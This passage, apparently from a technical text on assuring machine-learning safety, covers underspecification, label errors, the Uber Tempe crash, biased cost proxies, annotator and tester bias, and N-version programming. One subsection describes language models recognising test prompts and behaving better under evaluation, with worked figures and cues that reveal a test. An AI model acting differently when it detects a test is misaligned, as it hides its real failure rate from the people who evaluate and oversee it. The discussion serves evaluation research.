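In the pneumonia study, the shortcut lowered the loss, so repeating the training would probably have produced a network with the same fault. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a less predictable problem. A training process is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data. These models can behave very differently on data unlike the training data, and which one the developers get may depend on the random numbers used to start training.

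A toy detector shows how this comes about. Suppose it combines two signals, x₁ for an upright shape and x₂ for pale pavement below it:

**score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂**

The system reports a pedestrian if the score exceeds 0.5. In every image the company collected, both signals are 1 when there is a pedestrian and 0 when there is not. Any weights that add up to 1 therefore fit both the training data and the test data perfectly.

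Since the two signals always agree in the collected data, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays at its random starting value. If w₁ starts at 0.3 and w₂ at −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. If they start at −0.2 and 0.4, they end at 0.2 and 0.8. On dark asphalt, where x₂ is 0, the first detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.7 and detects him, while the second gives him 0.2 and misses him. The developers could not have told from the collected data which detector they had.

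D'Amour and colleagues looked for this in practice by training the same image network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. They compared the 50 copies on the ordinary test set and on several stress tests, whose inputs are designed to probe a particular behaviour. Most of the stress tests used severely distorted ImageNet photographs, and another, ObjectNet, used photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings.

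| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between the 50 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

If the pixelation scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 networks would be about 11 points apart. A network's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the distorted images.

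The effect is largest, though, on distortions so severe that all 50 networks fail most of the time, and the spread on ObjectNet is only twice that on the ordinary test. But networks with similar averages can still disagree about individual images. Two of the networks gave different answers for about 25% of ordinary ImageNet photographs in the categories that ObjectNet covers, and for 51% of the ObjectNet photographs.

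D'Amour and colleagues repeated the exercise on systems closer to practical use. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, using images from four types of camera. The copies' scores varied more on images from a fifth type than on the ordinary test, and by more than the smaller number of images would explain. Two copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar camera types but differed clearly in reliability on the new one. The evidence was weaker for a network that classifies skin conditions. Its copies differed more than chance would suggest on one of the four skin types examined, and the team calls that result exploratory.

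In a safety case, a stress test's result therefore applies only to the set of trained parameters that was tested. If a company retrains its detector on the same data with a new random seed, the ordinary test score will barely change, but the detector may behave differently in fog, so the company has to run the stress tests again. It could also train several copies and release the one that does best on the stress tests, but it would then have used those tests for tuning and would need different ones to evaluate the detector it chose.

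### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new data?

A serious objection to all this is that models that do better on familiar data may also reliably do better on new data. A developer could then keep improving the ordinary test score and expect performance on new data to improve too.

The evidence for such a relation is strong. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy on held-out data from the training source with its accuracy on data from elsewhere. They plotted both on a scale that stretches out the extremes, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for about ten times as much as going from 50% to 51%. On this scale the models fell close to a straight line. The rebuilt ImageNet tests had already shown this pattern, and Miller and colleagues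 found it for much larger changes. R² is the share of the variation in new-data accuracy that the line accounts for:

| Familiar data | New data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Newly collected photographs of the same kinds | 0.997 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new locations, networks pre-trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
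| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new locations, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |

The satellite result is especially relevant to safety because it is based on each model's score in its worst region, so the relation can hold for data a model handles poorly as well as for its average performance. Changing a model's size, settings or amount of training data moved it along the line and rarely off it.

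Models usually lose accuracy on new data, but by a predictable amount, so a developer who knew the line could work out the new accuracy from the old. However, drawing the line requires testing many models on labelled data from the new place, and a developer who had those data could test the model directly.

Miller and colleagues' results are also more compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues than they might seem. A line fitted to models that range from very poor to excellent can have an R² of 0.99 even if models with the same test score differ in how far they fall above or below it. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same test score, so the line can't be used to predict which copy will do better in a stress test.

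Accuracy on familiar data sometimes fails to predict accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues trained models to recognise breast cancer in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a hospital absent from the training data, where staining and imaging differed. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Strongly altering the training images, for example in colour, reduced it considerably.

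Models that are more accurate on familiar data can even do worse on new data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found this pattern on several real datasets. They note that many studies choose which models to examine by their accuracy on familiar data. Those studies would discard the models that do best on new data before testing them on it, and so could not have found the pattern.

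Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, identified two conditions that together are enough to make a model lose more accuracy on new data the harder it fits its training data. Some training labels are wrong, and the data have many features irrelevant to the task. A model can fit the wrong labels only by using irrelevant features. These features do little damage on familiar data, where they vary little, but they can change a lot at a new site. Both conditions are common in medical data, where labels often come from automatic readings of doctors' reports.

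A model's overall score can improve along the line while its score for an important subgroup falls. In an invented example, a new version of a pneumothorax detector relies more on the chest drain. Its detection rate rises by 5 percentage points among patients with a drain and falls by 10 points among those without. If 80% of patients have a drain, the overall detection rate rises by 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. It also rises by 2 points at a second hospital with the same mix of patients. On a plot of one hospital's detection rate against the other's, the new version appears to improve steadily along the line, even though it misses more of the patients without a drain, who are the ones in danger.

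High accuracy can also make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, had a second network to reject images unlike its training data, and many designs rely on something similar. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested such methods on 56 versions of an image classifier. More accurate versions tended to be better at flagging unfamiliar images up to an accuracy of about 76%, but worse beyond that. The training techniques that produce the highest accuracy compress the network's internal features into a narrower range, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. A team that improves its classifier therefore has to retest the rejection step.

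### Language models that recognise a test

The classifier that named image collections and the network that named hospitals could identify where their data came from. A capable language model can similarly recognize that a prompt comes from a test. Test prompts often have features that ordinary requests lack, such as a neatly posed dilemma, an invented company with a bland name, a tool that does nothing, or a temptation that is a little too convenient. Developers also train language models on web pages that include text about how researchers test such models.

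If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will understate its failure rate in ordinary use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model takes a forbidden action in 1% of ordinary tasks but in 0.1% of the tasks it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 0.1% = 0.28%, little more than a quarter of the rate in ordinary tasks. If it recognises 98%, the measured rate falls to about 0.12%.

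A model may detect that a question is a test even if it has never seen the question before, so this problem is separate from leakage. No way of dividing the data helps, because holding out a different part of the test set, or writing new questions and keeping them secret, produces more items that look like tests.

Researchers use two main methods to estimate whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and the results are not interchangeable. One is to show the model a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and ask it which are which. This measures what the model can distinguish when asked, and may overstate how often it does so unprompted. The other is to count how often the model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test, which misses any recognition it does not write down. Neither method measures how much recognition changes the model's behaviour. To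 measure that, researchers have to compare its behaviour on matched tasks that differ only in how much they resemble a test, and they can never be sure that they have removed every clue.

Building test tasks from records of real use removes many of the clues in the wording that reveal a test. It works less well for the most dangerous actions, because a tester cannot let a model attack a real hospital's network to see whether it would. Those tests need a simulated network, and the model could use any difference between the simulation and a real network to tell them apart.

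## How human assumptions enter the labels

Every error rate so far came from comparing a model's output with a recorded label and treating the label as correct. People decide what the labels are, and the same decisions usually apply to both the training and test data.

### Shared errors and random errors

Suppose annotators follow a labelling guide that excludes people mostly hidden behind parked cars, and such people make up 3% of the cases in both the training and test sets. A detector that learns to ignore them and makes no other mistakes has a measured error rate of 0%, while one that finds everyone has a rate of 3%, so a developer who trusts the test would release the detector that misses hidden people.

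For yes-or-no labels, write s for the share of cases with a systematic label error, c for the fraction of those errors that the model copies, and o for the model's mistakes on correctly labelled cases, as a share of all cases. Then

**true error = o + c × s**

**measured error = o + (1 − c) × s**

When s is 3%, the test result can be off by up to 3 percentage points in either direction, and adding more data labelled the same way will not reduce that error.

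Random label errors behave differently, because a model cannot learn to predict them. If e is the model's true error and r is the share of labels that are wrong at random, then

**measured error = e × (1 − r) + (1 − e) × r**

If a model's true error rate is 2% and 3% of the labels are wrong at random, its measured error rate is 1.94% + 2.94%, or about 4.9%. Random label errors therefore make a good model look worse than it is. A team that knows the share of wrong labels, r, can estimate the true error rate as e = (measured error − r) / (1 − 2r), but the estimate is too imprecise for a strict limit. With 3% wrong labels and 10,000 test examples, the corrected error rate of a detector that misses 2 in 1,000 has a margin of about ±0.37 percentage points, so the team could not tell it from one that misses 5 in 1,000.

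A label error rate of 3% is realistic. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average in ten widely used test sets. The rates ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for quick sketches, and most of the errors were systematic.

Assumptions can enter at each step between the idea of a label and the final score.

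| Step | Assumption it can add | Example for a pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the classes | Everything on the road fits one of them | A person pushing a bicycle has no class of her own |
| Choosing a measurable stand-in | The stand-in follows the real target | Accurate boxes count as safe detection |
| Selecting what gets labelled | The discarded data do not matter | Blurred clips never reach an annotator |
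| Writing the instructions | The wording covers everyone the car will meet | "A person on foot" leaves out wheelchair users |
| Judging borderline cases | Annotators settle doubts correctly | A dim shape at the kerb becomes a bin |
| Merging disagreements | The majority is right | Two of three annotators overlook a child |
| Correcting a model's proposals | People notice what the model missed | Nobody adds the box that the model left out |

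### Classes without a jaywalker

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other", and used the class to predict where each object would go. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated "other" objects as stationary. It assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, although it could predict a path from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

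The software changed its classification of the woman repeatedly.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
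| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified her, it ignored the positions it had already recorded for her, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

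People at Uber knew about jaywalkers. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, their human operators had occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block, and operator training covered this hazard. But the scheme of classes and goals did not account for jaywalkers.

A larger test set labelled with those four classes might not have exposed the problem. If the labelling guide had told annotators to mark anyone with a bicycle as a bicyclist, the test would have counted the software's classification 2.5 seconds before the crash as correct, even though that classification led the software to predict that she would travel along the lane.

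The classes were one of several causes. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and Uber rarely checked what its operators did. The software also delayed braking for one second after detecting the emergency, and it was designed not to brake hard unless that could prevent the collision.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed. When the company replayed the sensor data from the crash, the new version classified the woman correctly and began to brake more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. Because this crash had prompted many of the changes, the replay is weak evidence of how the software would handle other road users who don't fit its classes.

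### Cost as a stand-in for need

Developers often cannot record what they care about, so they choose a measurable quantity that should vary with it. In AMLAS, for example, Hawkins and colleagues turn the requirement to identify pedestrians into a rule that no box the model draws may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole person. A detector that misses someone draws no box and so does not break the rule, which means the rule is useful only alongside a limit on misses.

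A poor stand-in can do much more harm. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The health systems wanted the patients with the greatest need, but the software predicted the cost of each patient's care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

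The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

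Cost was a poor measure of need because unequal access to care meant that less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Across the sample, Black patients had 58% more active illnesses than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more. They made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits.

Testing the software on held-out patients would not have revealed this, because the test labels would also have been costs. According to SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, a set of slides on the study, the software predicted costs accurately for Black and White patients alike. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the software's scores with diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. Diagnoses also depend partly on access to care, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor has fewer chances to be diagnosed, so the count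 of illnesses may understate the gap.

### What reaches the annotators, and what they are told

Someone has to decide which data to label, often with little guidance. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people who worked on machine learning for critical systems, mainly in cars and telecommunications. Four reported a lack of guidelines for selecting training data, and the selection often followed poorly documented habits. Six said requirements for the variety or completeness of the data were missing. One had been told to collect data in varying weather but did not know what that meant.

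Heyn and colleagues also found that companies sometimes based the intended operating conditions on the data they already had. This undermines the safety argument, because a company that defines those conditions by its data will always find the data representative. The ten interviews are too few to show how common the practice is, and they predate the 2024 standard on AI safety in road vehicles.

Selection can also remove the cases that people find hard to judge. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, tested a network that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Graders could not fully assess 145 of the 1,958 test photographs (7.4%), so the results for disease severity cover only the other 1,813. The network also predicted whether a photograph was good enough to grade, so a clinic could retake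 the bad ones. If a clinic skipped that step, the published accuracy would not describe the clinic's results.

In the same study, one line of the grading instructions may have affected the network's score. The graders also looked for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, and used fatty deposits nearby as a sign of it. For the tuning images, deposits counted if they lay within two optic disc diameters of the centre, but for the test images the limit was one. The network missed 4 of the 79 test cases and raised 97 false alarms, some of which may be eyes that the wider definition would have counted as diseased. If the test set had also used the wider definition, the network might have scored better without being any more useful to patients.

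### Models that learn the annotator

Instructions leave room for personal habits, particularly when annotators write the examples as well as the answers. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examined three collections of language questions written by paid online workers. In two of the collections, a few workers wrote most of the examples. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one person wrote 24% of the examples.

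Geva and colleagues trained Google's language model BERT with and without a code identifying who wrote each question. The code contains no information about the question's subject, so it should not help. But with the code, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, although the CommonsenseQA gain could be due to chance. BERT could also recognise some authors from their writing alone.

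They then tested BERT on questions from five writers whose work was absent from the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than under a random split of the same size in all five trials, though each trial had only about 45 to 130 test questions, so the individual figures are rough. On the other two collections, accuracy fell in about half of the trials and rose in the rest.

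To test whether the unfamiliar authors had simply written harder questions, the researchers moved 10% to 30% of a prolific author's questions into the training data, while keeping the amount of training data the same. Accuracy on that author's questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, more than a few examples should help if the questions were merely difficult. In MNLI, which has over 400,000 examples and 380 authors, the change was marginal.

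Annotators who draw boxes around pedestrians have less room for personal style than people who write questions. But one annotator might consistently draw boxes too low or skip people inside bus shelters, and a random split would put that annotator's work in both the training and test data.

### Borderline cases and majority votes

When annotators disagree, teams usually take the majority answer, which removes many isolated mistakes. Krause and colleagues measured the errors that remain. Three retina specialists independently graded each of the 1,813 photographs on a five-step scale from no retinopathy to the most severe form. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus, a process called adjudication.

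The consensus identified 210 photographs with moderate or worse disease. Individually, the specialists had detected between 74% and 82% of them. Their majority vote had detected 185, or 88.1%, and had classified 22 of the other 25 as showing no disease at all.

That miss rate of 11.9% is close to the 13% we would expect if the three specialists had made their mistakes independently, so the vote worked about as well as a vote of three such graders can. But the specialists discussed only the photographs they disagreed on. If all three overlooked the same lesion, nobody discussed it and the consensus label was "healthy".

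A second panel of three ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and a specialist examined the 193 cases in which the panel's majority grade differed from the consensus. In 36% of these, the panel had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that can be the only sign of early disease. In another 20%, the graders disagreed about whether a mark was real or an artefact. Dust on a camera lens puts the same mark on many photographs, so it can cause the same error repeatedly.

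The choice of labels also changed the apparent quality of the networks. The table gives AUROC for detecting moderate or worse disease.

| Network | Scored against majority vote | Scored against consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original, with sharper images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final version | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Majority-vote labels made the two weaker networks look better than they were. The original network's input images were so small that a microaneurysm filled one pixel or less. It probably missed many of the same lesions as the graders, and the test counted these shared misses as correct. The final version improved on the middle one by 0.026 when scored against the consensus but by only 0.008 when scored against the vote. A team using the vote might have decided that the improvement was not worth the effort.

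### Labels that a model proposes

People cannot label everything that a large fleet records. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla had collected over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026. They describe pipelines in which large models, running outside the car, propose bounding boxes, lanes, traffic lights and signs. Software then checks these labels, and human experts verify complex scenes, such as those in which several road users block one another from view.

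If the same model labels both the training and test data, both sets are likely to contain the same errors. Suppose, with invented figures, that the labelling model misses 2% of pedestrians and human reviewers add boxes around 60% of those it missed. The remaining 0.8% have no box in either set. A detector that learns to ignore pedestrians like these would lose nothing on the test, although it would miss 8 in 1,000, four times a limit of 2 in 1,000. Missing boxes are also harder for annotators to correct than wrong ones, because finding them requires searching the whole image.

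Northcutt and colleagues provide some evidence on how people check a model's suggestions. They used a model to flag test labels that looked wrong, then showed each flagged example to five online workers, who could choose the original label, the model's alternative, both or neither. The workers confirmed about half of the flagged errors, including 2,916 among ImageNet's 50,000 test images.

Experts then reviewed a sample of the ImageNet images, spending 67 seconds on each compared with the workers' 5. Workers chose the model's alternative as the one correct label for 24.7% of the flagged images, and experts did so for 17.7%. Experts chose "neither" more often, for 10.6% of the images compared with 6.4%. Reviewers who spend less time on an image appear more likely to accept the model's alternative.

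Checking only what a model flags also leaves most errors in place. The model had not flagged 89% of the images in the set, and the experts found problems in 16% of those. Northcutt and colleagues therefore estimated that about 20% of ImageNet labels have a problem, up from the 6% they had first reported. By that estimate, about 70% of the errors were in images the model had not flagged.

"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" also tested whether models copy label errors. It ranked 34 networks on only the ImageNet images for which human reviewers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first against the original wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. We would expect this if larger networks learn the annotators' systematic mistakes.

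The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks, because a similar network, ResNet-50, had flagged the images. The test used only images for which people had chosen ResNet-50's prediction over the original label, which favours networks that make similar predictions. ResNet-50 itself came second. On the full test set, correcting the errors left the ranking of the 34 networks largely unchanged.

### Wrong answers in expert-written tests

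Tests of advanced AI systems often rely on an answer key or a program that checks the solution, and experts can get these wrong too. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. The update, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. In July 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its programming tasks were broken.

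An error in an answer key usually makes a capable system look weaker. If all the broken tasks rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score about 70%. The actual maximum score is less certain because a broken task can also accept a wrong solution.

When a developer uses a low score as evidence of safety, tests that reject correct answers can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a company argues that its model is safe to release because it solves only 50 of 100 hacking tasks, below a limit of 60%. If 30 of the tasks reject correct solutions, the model may have solved 50 of the 70 that worked, or 71%. For a pedestrian detector, by contrast, the dangerous label errors are those that count a missed pedestrian as a correct result.

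### How well the remedies work

Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the training and test data. Their experiments show that this removes the advantage a model gains from learning the annotators' habits. It doesn't remove assumptions in the instructions, because two groups who read "a person on foot" will both leave out wheelchair users.

The test team needs to write its own labelling guide from the safety requirement, without reading the developers' guide. Both teams can then label the same sample. If one team labels 1,000 people and the other labels 1,030, the extra 30 show where the definitions differ, and someone responsible for safety can decide which definition is right. The comparison will not reveal a group that both guides omit.

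An "unclear" option lets annotators avoid guessing, but the developers must decide what to do with the unclear cases. Suppose these cases make up 5% of the test set, and closer study would show that the model is wrong on 20% of them and on 1% of the rest. If the developers drop the unclear cases, they measure an error rate of 1%, while the true rate is 1.95%. A team should report how many cases it dropped and, where possible, judge how the system behaved in them. For example, if nobody can tell whether a dark shape is a person or a bin, the team could require the car to slow down.

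Once a team has paid for the labels, keeping every annotator's answer costs little. The team can then report, for example, one miss rate for pedestrians whom all five annotators marked and another for those whom only three marked. These rates would show whether a detector fails mostly on people who are also hard for humans to see.

Adjudication is slower, but teams need it mainly for the data on which they judge a model. Krause and colleagues adjudicated 3,737 tuning images, equal to 0.22% of their training images, and left the training labels unchanged. They credit adjudication with much of their network's improvement, but they also enlarged the training set, sharpened the input images and changed the network's design, so it is hard to tell how much adjudication contributed. Its value for testing is clearer, because scoring the same networks against the consensus revealed a difference that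 was mostly hidden when they were scored against the vote.

Measurements that do not depend on annotators' judgement can expose errors that all the annotators share. For macular oedema, Krause and colleagues suggest adding optical coherence tomography, which images the layers of the retina and can show swelling that a flat photograph cannot. A test pedestrian can carry a satellite positioning device that records her position even if no annotator would have drawn a box around her.

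Sometimes later events show whether a prediction was right. The software predicted 3.9 seconds before the Tempe crash that the object would travel along the next lane, and the sensors then recorded it moving across the road. Comparing predicted paths with actual ones on earlier trips could have revealed similar errors around jaywalkers, even if nobody had labeled them as jaywalkers. The comparison would have had to keep following each object when its classification changed, which the software itself did not do.

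These measurements are still stand-ins. Blood sugar is a more direct sign of illness than cost, but it doesn't capture everything that makes a patient need extra care.

### When annotators disagree for good reason

Some researchers argue that teams should not merge disagreements at all, because a case may have no single right answer. ImageNet provides evidence for this. Of the 2,916 errors the workers confirmed, only 1,428 had one clear correction. In 597 cases both the original label and the alternative were correct, usually because the photograph contained two things. In 293 neither label was correct, and in 598 the workers could not agree. Forcing one label onto an image with more than one object makes a model's score depend partly on whether it picks the object the annotator had in mind.

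The retina study partly supports the opposite view. Many of the specialists' disagreements disappeared once they agreed on more precise definitions, and others arose because someone had overlooked a lesion. Preserving an oversight as a legitimate difference of opinion would make the test worse. But for some photographs, the official definitions did not settle whether the disease was moderate or severe. The specialists agreed on a rule that made the labels consistent, though another panel could have put the boundary elsewhere.

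A hospital still has to decide whether to refer each patient, and a majority vote is often the wrong way to decide because it treats a missed disease and an unnecessary referral as equally bad. If a missed case does 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary referral, the hospital should refer anyone whose chance of disease is above 1 in 20. When one specialist out of three suspects disease, the patient's chance may well be above that threshold, but a majority vote labels the patient healthy. A team that keeps the individual grades can apply the hospital's threshold later, and can change it if the system moves to a clinic where the relative harm of the two errors is different.

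The share of votes is only a rough guide to that chance, because annotators who make the same assumption, such as that every pedestrian is on foot, can all choose the same wrong label.

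## Test designers' assumptions and the value of independent testers

Test designers decide which situations a system is tested in. A plan for testing an automated car might put a child on a painted crossing, then vary the child's size, the weather and the clutter in the scene. People describe a street in these terms, but a model trained on examples may respond to something else in the same scene. The plan can therefore look complete to its designers and still leave important parts of the model's behaviour untested. Koopman, Kane and Black called this problem human test scenario bias in a 2019 passage, which Safe Autonomy republished as *Human Test Scenario Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*.

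In one hypothetical case, a car has learned to predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road from the colour of his shirt, because the two happened to be correlated in the training data. The test plan doesn't vary shirt colour because its designers didn't realise the model relied on it.

Suppose the plan combines five body sizes, four kinds of weather and three levels of light, and every test dummy wears a grey shirt. The team runs all 60 scenarios and reports full coverage, but it has tested only one shirt colour. Adding a second colour would raise the number to 120, which the team could still run. But a model might use many other details that nobody listed, and adding every combination of 20 such details, with two values each, to the original plan would take about 63 million scenarios.

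Clothing did matter to SMIRK, the simulated braking system that often rejected the construction worker.

The same bias affects how engineers explain failures. Suppose the car hits a dummy in a red shirt in the rain. Engineers who think of rain as a hazard will probably add rainy images to the training data and rerun the test. If the dummy now wears a grey shirt, the car may pass, and the team will record the rain problem as fixed, even though the red shirt may have caused the failure. Koopman, Kane and Black therefore want any safety argument that relies on human-designed tests or human explanations of failures to address this bias.

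### Testing what the specification describes

Testers of conventional software also tend to test for the behavior they expect. In the two experiments reported in *Why software testing is sometimes ineffective* (Teasley and colleagues, 1994), people with varying expertise tested programs against written specifications and tended to test only what the specification said the program should do. Greater expertise and more complete specifications reduced this tendency but did not remove it. It is related to a broader habit that psychologists call confirmation bias, which is looking for evidence that supports one's beliefs.

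*A controlled experiment on time pressure and confirmation bias* asked 42 graduate students to write test cases from a specification, some in 30 minutes and the others in 60. The researchers classified each test by whether it checked something the specification described or went beyond it. For example, if the specification says only that a phone-number field accepts digits, typing a plus sign for an international prefix goes beyond it. The students wrote considerably more tests of described behaviour than tests that went beyond the specification, and time pressure did not make the imbalance worse.

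These results are stronger evidence that testers favour checking the described behaviour than that this habit does harm. Testers have to check that behaviour, so some imbalance is sensible, and the students never ran their tests, so nobody knows how many faults the tests would have missed. The habit is more worrying for learned systems, because the specification of a pedestrian detector mentions wheelchairs only if someone thought of them. Salman, Waseem and colleagues say in *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* that remedies are also scarce.

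### Why two teams overlook the same conditions

The usual remedy is a separate test team, and most standards call for some independence between development and testing. Such a team can catch conditions that the developers overlooked only if it does not overlook the same ones.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled a similar question for N-version programming, in which separate teams write several programs for the same task and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. Their mathematics also applies to test teams. Imagine all the teams that a company might hire, and write θ(x) for the probability that a team picked at random overlooks condition x. If two teams never communicate, the chance that both overlook x is θ(x)². Averaging over all conditions gives

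**chance that both overlook a condition = mean(θ²) = mean(θ)² + variance(θ)**

The first term is the answer we would get if we assumed the teams' oversights were independent. The variance measures how much θ differs between conditions, and it is zero only if every condition is equally easy to overlook. That is implausible for a street, where nearly every team will think of rain and few will think of a person being pushed backwards in a wheelchair.

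Suppose θ, the probability that a team overlooks a condition, is 0.05 for 90% of conditions and 0.8 for the other 10%, the hard ones. One team overlooks 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 12.5% of conditions on average. If the teams' oversights were independent, two teams would both overlook 0.125², or 1.6%. The model gives 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 6.6%, about four times as much, and the ratio grows with more teams.

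| Teams | Overlooked by all, assuming independence | Overlooked by all, in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 3.3% |
| 10 | Practically 0% | 1.1% |

If the developers have overlooked a condition, the probability that a test team of the same kind will overlook it too is 0.066 / 0.125, or 53%. The probability is this high, even though the teams haven't copied each other, because a condition the developers overlooked is probably one of the hard ones.

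Comparing the teams' lists can therefore be falsely reassuring. Out of 1,000 conditions, each team would list about 875, and about 816 would be on both lists. A standard way to estimate the total, which ecologists use to count animals from two rounds of trapping, is to multiply the lengths of the two lists and divide by the number of conditions on both, which gives 938. The two lists together contain 934 conditions, so the teams would conclude that about 4 are missing, when 66 are.

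The gap can be much wider when failures are rare. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an invented example in which a randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but the model gives 0.37%, about 110 times as much. They also note that nobody can measure θ for a new project, because that would require many teams to do the same job. A safety case therefore can't take a figure from the model, but it can't justify multiplying two teams' miss rates either.

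### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of independence, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification, after being told not to discuss the work. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each had to pass its own set of 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million inputs. The researchers judged the outputs by comparing them with those of another program, which they had already tested extensively.

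Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Some shared faults came from overlooking possible cases. For instance, to check whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of the computer's limited precision. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The specification had already been used and corrected in an earlier experiment, and Knight and Leveson did not think it had caused the common faults.

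Using several programs still helped. On average, a system that took the majority output of three programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs, compared with 0.07% for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the figure would have been about 0.0001%. Littlewood and colleagues add that results varied widely, with some three-program systems considerably less reliable than some single programs.

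The experiment drew strong criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and from three of his former students. They objected that the programmers were students on a class project, that the task was small, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the development process was casual. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before acceptance.

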